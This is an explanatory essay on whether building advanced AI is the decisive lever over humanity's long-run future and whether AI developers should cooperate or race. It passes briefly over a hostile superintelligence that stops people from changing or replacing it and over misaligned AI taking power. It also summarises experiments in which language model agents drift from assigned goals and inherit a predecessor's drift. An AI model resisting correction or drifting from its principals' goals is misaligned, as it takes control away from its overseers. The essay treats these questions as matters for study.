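# Is the creation of advanced AI the main point of leverage over the long-run future, and should its developers cooperate or compete?

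## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that the creation of advanced AI will do more than any other event to determine how the long-run future goes. The long-run future here means everything still to come for civilisation, which could last millions of years or longer. Machines far more capable than people, or whoever controlled them, could make their position permanent. Later generations might then lack the room to change course that most wars, elections and inventions leave them.

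The claim raises two questions. Is it true? And if it is, how should the developers of such AI behave towards one another? A developer here is any company, state project or research group that builds the most capable AI systems. Developers could work together to make catastrophe unlikely and accept whichever tolerable future results. Or they could compete, each hoping to build such AI first so that its own idea of a good future prevails.

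Whether AI developers should cooperate or compete depends on how much the creation of advanced AI determines the long-run future. If AI is one important technology among several, as electricity was, later people could repair the harm done by a company that built it badly, and a company that built it first would grow rich only until its rivals caught up. Governments have long experience of both problems. But if the creation of AI settles the long-run future, nobody could repair a serious mistake made then, which is a reason for extreme care. Prevailing then would also be worth more than prevailing at any other time, which is a reason to race. So people who agree that AI is decisive can and do disagree completely about what its developers should do.

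### The main terms

Leverage is how much a given effort, made at a given time, changes the expected value of the long-run future. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A month of argument over one clause of a constitution has a lot of leverage while the delegates are still drafting it, and much less a century later, when changing the clause takes a national campaign. An event can be momentous and offer no leverage. An asteroid too big to deflect, for example, would determine humanity's future, but nobody could change the outcome. So calling AI the main point of leverage means that people can affect how its creation goes, and that effort spent there does more for the long-run future than the same effort spent elsewhere.

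Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A system that writes software better than most programmers but cannot manage a building site is not AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs have long been far better than the best human players, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in physics, strategy and persuasion.

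An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A virus that killed everyone would be one. So would a worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow, even if most people survived under it. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, because the loss of potential would not be permanent.

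Satisficing means accepting any outcome above a threshold instead of seeking the best one. A house seller satisfices by taking the first offer above £300,000 rather than holding out for the highest possible bid. A satisficing developer would be content with any future in which people were safe, free and prosperous, including one organised along lines it would never have chosen. People disagree about how much it would give up by doing so. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that a future most people would call a utopia could still be worth only a small fraction of the best one humanity could feasibly reach.

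### Where the ideas came from

The argument about machines that design machines goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument does not establish how fast this would happen, and progress could level off if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before.

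Good already saw reasons for both haste and care. Good wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", but also that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The idea that some periods matter far more than others comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history" (both passages are collected in the entry *Hinge of history* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement). His reason was that science and technology were giving people the power to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity used this power wisely, it would survive its most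 dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 address he added that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the critical period for the universe as well. Other philosophers dispute all of these claims. Even if Parfit is right, his claim is about several centuries and technology in general, and does not single out one event in the history of AI.

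In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003), then a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how many people an advanced civilisation could support if it spread through the local supercluster of galaxies. On his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay in getting there loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he argued that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

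That conclusion applies to people who want to maximise the total number of worthwhile lives, whoever lives them. Bostrom accepted that someone who cares mainly about people already alive would reach a different one. If advanced technology could greatly extend life, people now living have a large stake in its arriving before they die of old age, so speed has some value to weigh against safety. Even a developer with no rivals could have this reason to go fast.

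Later writers treated Good's machine as central to humanity's future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, warned in a 2008 book chapter that an AI might make a sudden, large jump in intelligence, so work on making it safe would have to come first. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that humanity would probably get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe, because a hostile one would stop people from replacing it or changing its aims.

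Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought the argument to a wider audience in 2021 with a series of essays on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that this could be the most important century in history, because people will probably develop AI within it that can automate science. In a later overview, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, he suggested that AI might pack hundreds of years of scientific and technological progress into a few months. A developer a few months ahead could then have technology that was in effect centuries ahead of everyone else's. Karnofsky accepted that this makes it "enormously important who leads the way", and that helping a particular country or coalition get there first is one way to try to improve the future.

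He also thought people make too much of it, because they find it more exciting to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to avoid an outcome that is bad for everyone, and because they are too confident about who the good guys are. These are fair warnings about how people come to favour racing. But they do not make winning any less valuable, and someone with strong grounds for distrusting a particular rival could accept both and race anyway.

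### Why one premise supports both care and racing

A small calculation makes the disagreement easier to locate. Take a developer with one rival, and let it score possible futures from 0, for an existential catastrophe, to 100, for the future it would bring about itself. All the numbers are made up. It gives the rival's future a score of 60. If both developers work carefully, they have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and each is equally likely to finish first. To get the expected value, multiply each score by its probability and add:

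0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 72

Now suppose the developer hurries while its rival stays careful. Its chance of finishing first rises to 80%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops to 75%:

0.75 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60) = 69

Care is slightly better. But if the developer thinks worse of its rival and scores the rival's future at 20, care is worth 54 and hurrying is worth 63. The two are equal when the score is 50.

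The importance of AI does not affect that ranking. If the creation of AI matters a million times as much as any earlier invention, every score rises by the same factor and the better option stays the same. But the gap between the options grows relative to everyday concerns such as this year's profits, so a developer that becomes convinced AI is decisive has a much stronger motive to choose whichever option it already thought best.

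So the dispute over racing depends on other quantities: how much hurrying raises the risk of catastrophe, how much it improves the chance of finishing first, and how bad the rival's future would be. Reasonable people can estimate each very differently. The calculation also leaves out the rival's response. If the rival hurries too, the odds of finishing first return to even, and both developers face the extra danger.

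### AI research by AI in late 2026

The choice became a practical one during 2026, as AI took over part of the work of building its own successors, much as Good had imagined. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September, tracks how much of the company's AI research its own models perform. In August its model Claude "led" about 26% of that work, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy, and the company used Claude models to rate it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August AI agents did 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work in the company's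 research organisation. It sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, though people still set the priorities. Effort is not the same as progress, which makes an outside estimate more useful. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and judged that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation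 gives superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The same weekend that OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### What could count as evidence

Directly testing the claim about the long-run future would require comparing, over a very long time, many copies of the world, some in which people created advanced AI well and some in which they did it badly. Nobody has even one finished case, so work on the question of leverage relies mostly on philosophical argument. Such argument can expose a hidden premise or show that two beliefs are inconsistent, but it cannot supply the probabilities needed to calculate an expected value.

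Evidence on cooperation and competition is more varied. Mathematical models of races show what developers would do given certain aims and information, and the results are only as good as those assumptions. In experiments, researchers put people or language models into simulated races and record what they choose. The behaviour is real, but the stakes are a modest payment or a score, so it is hard to know how far these choices carry over to a decision about the fate of civilisation.

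Historical cases involve real stakes, which experiments lack. States have raced to build nuclear weapons, for example, and have also signed treaties to limit them. But there are few such cases, and they differ from AI in ways that could matter a great deal, such as how easily one side can count what the other has built. The conduct of AI developers is more direct evidence, because they are the organisations that face the choice. But their conduct up to December 2026 took place before AGI, under commercial pressure and with rivals close behind, and a developer that believed it was months from superintelligence might act quite differently.

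## How advanced AI could fix the course of the future

Rulers have often tried to fix the course of the future, but almost nothing they set up has lasted. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Leaders die and their heirs want something else, soldiers change sides, foreign armies invade, and people who had no power gain it through new technology. If these things keep happening after AGI is created, the effects of creating it well or badly will fade, and AI will offer no special leverage over the long run.

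Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their claim depends on two major conditions. Someone must first learn to build AI that reliably pursues the goals its designers intend, which researchers call solving the alignment problem. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers must also agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

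Lock-in, as defined here following Finnveden and colleagues, is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. A society can have one feature locked in while others still change. For example, a world constitution that let voters decide everything except whether to abolish voting would lock in democracy but leave tax rates open. A locked-in feature may also still be possible to change, as long as change is very unlikely. A dictator who could hand over power but almost certainly never will has locked in the dictatorship.

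Lock-in has no sharp boundary, so the philosopher William MacAskill uses a looser idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have turned out differently, lasts about as long as civilisation does, and predictably changes civilisation's value. His example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence is created. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still make the distant future better or worse on average.

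### Storing values without loss

Written documents preserve values badly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by modern technology, and they did not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would think. Finnveden and colleagues propose instead storing a mind that later generations could start up and consult. It could be a detailed software copy of a human brain, or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing with the institution's founders how their principles apply in difficult cases.

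A mind that runs on a computer is a very long string of digits, and engineers already know how to protect digits by keeping spare copies. Suppose an institution stores the file at several sites, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its copy in any month. At the end of the month, staff replace the lost copies from the surviving ones. The file is gone for good only if every site fails in the same month. If the sites fail independently, the chance of that with *n* copies is (1/1000)ⁿ. A million years contains 12 million months, which gives these results:

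| Copies | Chance of total loss in a month | Chance of total loss in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | almost certain |
| 2 | 1 in a million | almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | about 1.2% |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 83,000 |
| 5 | 1 in a thousand trillion | about 1 in 83 million |

Each extra copy costs the same as the last and makes total loss in any month a thousand times less likely. But this assumes that copies fail independently. Suppose an event that destroys every copy at once happens on average once in ten million years. It could be a world war or a faulty update that staff install everywhere. The chance of loss over a million years is then about 10%, whether there are five copies or five hundred.

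Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but a poor one for large disasters, so they would spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space. Distance protects well against earthquakes, but much less against a mistaken order carried out at every site.

Repetition can also protect a mind while it is running. Several machines perform each part of the computation and pass on the most common result. For a computation of *w* steps, the protected version takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, so protection multiplies the number of steps by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the computation.

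### Staffing an institution with loyal AI

Stored values have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Human officials and soldiers have ambitions of their own, so every government depends on people who might desert it. AGI could do all of their jobs, and if an institution were staffed by AI that shared its goals, nobody inside it would want a coup.

Nobody has solved alignment, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge arguments that it could be very hard. But they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, for three reasons. First, AI at about the human level would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. Second, a dominant institution could ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods that a company under competitive pressure could not use. Third, the AI's values would only need to be close to those of its makers. For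 example, a system built to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases and still stop every flagrant one.

If alignment fails, they think it more likely that misaligned AI would end up ruling the world than that ordinary history would resume. MacAskill adds that such AI would probably build a growing civilisation. Failure would then lead to a different lock-in. This is a good reason to think the stakes are high whether or not alignment succeeds, but it does not show that the misaligned civilisation would be stable. An AI that emerged because nobody understood how to give machines lasting goals might also struggle to give lasting goals to its successors.

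### Keeping the values from drifting

Even a well-aligned AGI has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. If it kept its goals in a separate file, it could learn about the world without changing them. But an AGI might hold its goals the way people seem to hold their values, as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that can all change with experience.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences against drift. The institution could regularly return each AI to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. Before an important decision, it could start an original copy that had never had the chance to drift, tell it about the situation, and follow its judgement. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution could also put a question to many copies with slightly different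 experiences and take a majority vote. It could keep its AIs away from any argument that regularly changed AIs' minds. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

Language models provide some early evidence on drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found that all the agents they tested tended to drift further from their goals when a task was long, required them to adapt and put them under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to favour companies with low emissions. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 rounds, but when they took over from an older model that had already strayed, several continued in the wrong direction.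 Only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently across versions of the experiment.

In that experiment the drift came from the record of what the older model had done, so wiping the record would have removed it, which favours resetting. But a freshly reset AI needs a briefing before it can judge a new situation, and an AI that has drifted might write it. Finnveden and colleagues would brief several copies in different ways and let the copies discuss how to brief one another, which should help if at least some of the briefings are sound. The experiment also left the models' parameters unchanged, whereas an AI that learned for centuries would presumably keep changing its own, and that kind of drift could be harder to find.

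Majority votes have a narrower use. Finnveden and colleagues recommend them against drift that is effectively random. If 15 judges each made a mistake one time in ten, independently, a majority of them would be wrong about once in 30,000 decisions. Shared mistakes weaken this protection, as they did with the stored copies. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If each of *N* voters is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between them, the share of correct votes has a variance of

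p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as voters join, but if ρ is 0.2, it never falls below a fifth of p(1 − p). The average vote of a million voters with that correlation therefore varies at least as much as the average vote of five independent ones.

Existing models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Some of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one, but when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Copies of a single AI would have even more in common than models from the same developer.

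Using a mixture of designs would help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models of similar ability, and the more diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests. But an institution that mixed designs would have to align each one separately. The tests also used mostly questions with known answers, while an institution checking its own values could compare them only with the original copies.

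### A power that nobody could overthrow

Finally, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution begins with uncontested economic and military dominance, and argue that it could keep that dominance against outsiders. Loyal AIs could outnumber people and watch for attempts to build dangerous weapons or a rival power. In the extreme case, a separate AI could watch each person all the time.

They put the 2022 price of renting computing power similar to a human brain's at about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. They note that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the annual cost to about $2.3 trillion, but a sixfold fall would leave it at roughly today's world output. So total surveillance depends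 on cheaper computing or on the enormous growth that AGI might bring. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution mainly has to control very destructive weapons and unauthorised travel into space.

Natural disasters seem a smaller concern. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. In a few billion years the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, so anything meant to last longer would have to leave.

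Rival societies are a more serious difficulty. Karnofsky acknowledges this in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case for this century's importance. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad, and better technology does not obviously change that. He sees three ways military competition might end anyway. One power might get so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack.

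If competition continued, the long-run result might still be predictable. The most aggressive and hardest-working beings could spread until they filled most of the galaxy, regardless of what anyone wanted. The long-run future would then depend largely on whether people prevented that competition before it took hold.

An alien civilisation could be as strong as the institution, or stronger. But Finnveden and colleagues think first contact is probably billions of years away, so aliens cast doubt on the claim about trillions of years but hardly affect the claim about millions. Aliens also complicate the usual view that human extinction is the most permanent event. MacAskill puts the chance that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilisation at over 50% if most other mammals survived. If all life on Earth died out, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle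 this part of the cosmos. Extinction would then partly determine who occupies the region, as well as whether anyone does.

### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues call the claims about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that stability for a trillion years is possible.

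But all of this concerns what people could do, and perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution that its own makers could not later change. Perhaps most people would come to similar conclusions about what is good if they thought for long enough, and then it would matter less who built such an institution first. The paper raises both possibilities, and it also predicts that reaching agreement between the major powers will be a much larger obstacle than cost.

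One reason to expect lock-in eventually is that a society can enter it at any time but may be unable to leave. Suppose the chance of entering a permanent state is 0.1% a year. The chance of having entered one is then 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. This argument assumes that the yearly chance does not fall towards zero, as it might if people learned to guard against lock-in, and it gives no reason to expect lock-in during any particular century.

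MacAskill argues that the decisive moment could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the American founders may even turn out to have achieved it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its constitutional values into the institutions that follow.

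Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. If each period carries a 10% risk of losing power, a government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which would take it a little past 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. So rulers have to get better at holding on to power fast enough that the remaining risks add up to a small total.

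### Other routes to permanence

MacAskill describes several mechanisms, including AI-run institutions and immortality. Death regularly removes rulers and the generation that supported them. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into software, he could have lived on and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, because rivals and revolutions remove most dictators before old age does. Immortality would therefore help rulers most if they already had forces that would never desert them.

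People may also gain the power to design their successors. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AIs, whose preferences their makers can choose, and parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose population was designed to approve of the regime would not need to spy on people. Even without a dictator, each generation could make the next one share its moral opinions, including mistaken ones that young people might otherwise reject.

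Adults might also edit themselves. A religious believer could remove their own capacity for doubt, along with any wish to have it back. If such people held power and lived for a very long time, that one decision could affect society throughout their lives.

Other mechanisms remove sources of disruption. Once a civilisation reached technological maturity, meaning it had discovered essentially every important technology, no new invention could threaten whoever was in charge. Power might also become concentrated in one country or person, which would end pressure from rivals. A dictator could also ignore opposing arguments, and MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be cruel.

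Settling space could make a division of power permanent even if nobody dominated. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed them first could keep them, and the rule for sharing them out would affect the balance of power from then on. MacAskill calculates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the reachable galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. The assumption about defence is the weak point. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that defenders could surround a star with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light, but they know of no standard treatment of the question.

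MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, reducing the variance by a third is like learning enough to move from 50–50 odds to about 79–21. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity, which is one reason he favours work on improving the futures in which people survive.

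The estimate is his personal judgement, not the result of a model. It also leaves two thirds of the variance for later centuries, so even someone who argues that the coming decades are important does not expect them to settle most of what is at stake. A fall in variance also gives people leverage only if they can affect what causes the fall.

### Is AI the main point of leverage or the first of several?

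People might conquer ageing or settle other star systems without AGI, perhaps over many centuries. On this view, AI matters more than these developments because it would make them happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that AI's cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, total research effort will grow much faster. They expect this to produce at least a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

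They illustrate this by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. About 200 days would pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would not think any faster, and many institutions would keep to their usual timetables.

The acceleration would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. If so, software for surveillance and loyal armies could arrive well before a cure for ageing. Existing rulers could then use it to entrench themselves before some of the other mechanisms existed.

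AI would also change the other dangers. It could make engineered pathogens easier to produce, but it could also help people detect outbreaks and develop protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid technological progress would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. An aligned superintelligence might then solve some of the problems this progress had caused.

The creation of advanced AI may not settle everything that comes after it. If developers solved alignment and many countries had similar systems, those countries would still have to decide who may claim other star systems, which rights digital minds should have, and whether a treaty enforced by AI may last forever. Any of these decisions could matter for millions of years. AI would then be the first of several points of leverage, and later decision-makers would have better advice than anyone has now. MacAskill and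 Moorhouse take roughly this view and reject the idea that everything depends on alignment because a friendly superintelligence would sort out the rest.

The answer changes if AI gives one developer or country overwhelming power, because that actor's values would then decide all of those later questions. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance would probably become far more powerful than the others, because accelerating growth magnifies a lead. In ordinary exponential growth, a country that stays one year ahead of another remains larger by the same ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which an economy's size is e raised to the power t², where t is time. A country one unit of time ahead is about 20 times larger than its rival at t = 1, and about 150 times larger at t = 2. The example assumes that growth keeps accelerating and that the rival cannot catch up by copying. If either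 assumption fails, power could remain divided.

Karnofsky thinks this century would be the most important one for humanity even if lock-in were impossible, because it would be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by people to one run by something very different. This is a serious reason to care how AI is built, but it is weaker as an argument about the long-run future, since billions of unpredictable years could undo whatever people achieved.

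The years around the creation of AI could be the best time to influence the long-run future even if alignment is only one of the things worth influencing, because some decisions that have little to do with alignment may also have to be made early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before progress accelerates. A country that thinks it might lose the race to AGI has a reason to sign such an agreement, but it has much less reason once it has won.

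## Reasons to doubt that AI is the decisive point

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill argued that people alive now are very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live, because far more people may live in the future than have lived so far, and they will probably know more. By 2025 he gave the present much more weight, and estimated that events this century would determine about a third of the variance in the future's value.

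MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. MacAskill takes the hinge-of-history claim to mean that people alive today are among the most influential, say the top million, out of an astronomical number of people.

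### A very low starting probability

Before looking at any evidence, MacAskill treats himself as a random member of everyone who ever lives. His chance of being among the million most influential people is then a million divided by the total number of people. If that total is a hundred trillion, the chance is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, the total could be a trillion trillion, which would make the chance one in a million trillion.

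Evidence can raise a low probability, and the Bayes factor measures by how much. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and it multiplies the odds. To get from a probability of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the odds have to rise from about 1 to 100 million to 1 to 9:

1/100,000,000 × 11,000,000 ≈ 1/9

MacAskill rounds the required factor to 10 million. A randomised trial that only just reaches conventional statistical significance has a factor of about 3. Enough independent evidence could close this gap, because the factors multiply, and 15 such trials would have a combined factor of about 14 million. But the arguments for AI's importance share many premises, so they are far from independent.

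A single observation can also be enough to justify believing something very improbable. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards sees a sequence that had a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and is right to believe it. MacAskill accepts this, but thinks the hinge claim is more like a pack that comes out in perfect order, where the obvious explanation is that nobody shuffled it. For the hinge claim, the obvious explanation is bad reasoning. People notice the events of their own time more than those of other times, and those who want action on extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

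In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill roughly estimated the strength of this evidence. If people in only one century of the past 10,000 years would have had evidence as convincing as ours that they lived at the hinge, the Bayes factor is at most 100, which would raise a probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

These arguments count against believing both that AI will settle the long-run future and that it is about to arrive. Someone who expected decisive AI in the year 2900 would not be claiming that their own generation was especially important. In 2020 MacAskill could fairly complain that the case rested on informal arguments instead of data. There is now data on how fast AI is advancing, including the measured acceleration of AI research during 2026, but the case that its effects would be permanent still rests on informal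 arguments.

MacAskill's calculation also assumes that a vast number of people will live. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this departs from Parfit's idea, because Parfit called the present the hinge of history partly on the grounds that humanity might not survive it. If people knew they were at the hinge in MacAskill's sense, they would know that humanity was going to survive, so preventing extinction would not be urgent.

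Mogensen therefore lets the number of people still to come be uncertain. Call it *N*, counted in millions, so that the chance of being in the top million is 1/*N*. The right starting probability is the average of 1/*N* over the possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people will live. Then

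E(1/*N*) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000

while 1/E(*N*) is about one in a million trillion. From 1 in 77,000, reaching 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of only about 8,600.

Almost all of that higher probability comes from the case in which humanity dies out soon, so that few other generations could be the most influential. MacAskill had already added a note to his 2019 post saying that the claim worth testing is that this is the most influential time and that an enormous future follows. That joint claim still has a tiny prior probability. But people deciding whether to work on extinction risk don't know whether the future will be short or enormous, and its size may depend on what they do. The low prior is a good reason to distrust anyone who feels sure of being at the centre of history, but not to ignore a danger that people can examine directly.

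### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on the prior, is that influence over the long-run future has risen with scientific and moral knowledge. Because knowledge should keep growing, he concludes that the most influential people are probably not yet born. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have tried to improve the long-run future directly or passed the money on to people today. That person believed that witches could summon storms, did not know about the risk from asteroids and could not have reduced it. They probably also thought slavery natural and approved of torturing heretics. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter.

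Mogensen points out that this argument works only if the present is more influential than any earlier time. By MacAskill's own method, that is unlikely, because at least 100 billion people have already lived.

He also finds the definition unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count changing a society's values through its religious institutions as direct spending. A grant to train AI safety researchers could be either. Defining investment as anything done for the sake of the distant future wouldn't help, because then everything a longtermist does would be investment, with nothing left to compare it with.

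Even with a clear definition, a rising trend in what direct spending achieves would not show that people should save. That depends on whether investing now is worth more than spending now, and the example of 1600 does not include that comparison. Mogensen imagines a case in which the values of spending and investing have always been equal and have risen together. The trend would then be exactly as MacAskill describes, but someone choosing between the two today would have no reason to prefer either.

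The claim that this is the most influential time ever is much stronger than the claim that it is influential enough to act on. MacAskill replies that if a later time will be more influential, altruists should save their resources for it. But he accepted in the 2019 post that even a 0.1% chance that this is the most influential time might justify putting significant resources into the work that would be best if it were. He also thinks today's rapid growth is strong evidence that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth has to be a brief phase.

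### Why high risk is not enough

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that a high risk of extinction tends to make preventing extinction less valuable, unless the risk soon falls. People who think AI might well cause extinction usually take this as a reason to think that preventing it is enormously valuable.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is

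*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, leaving later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving secures this century's value, *v*, plus the value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

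*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The value of cutting risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is, because a world in greater danger gains more safety from the cut but has less future to save. If the risk *r* is 20% and the effort cuts that risk by a tenth (*f* = 10%), the effort is worth 0.1 centuries.

The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is *r* this century and then falls permanently to a much lower rate, *q*. Surviving this century is now worth *v*/*q*, and the gain is

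*f* × *r* × *v*/*q*

With *q* at 0.01%, this is 0.1 × 0.2 × *v*/0.0001, or 200 centuries. The same effort is now 2,000 times as valuable because risk falls after the effort ends.

Thorstad uses the name "time of perils" hypothesis for the view that risk is high now but will soon be low. The fall in risk has to be both steep and early. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth. The first row uses the formula above, and the other rows come from Thorstad.

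| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
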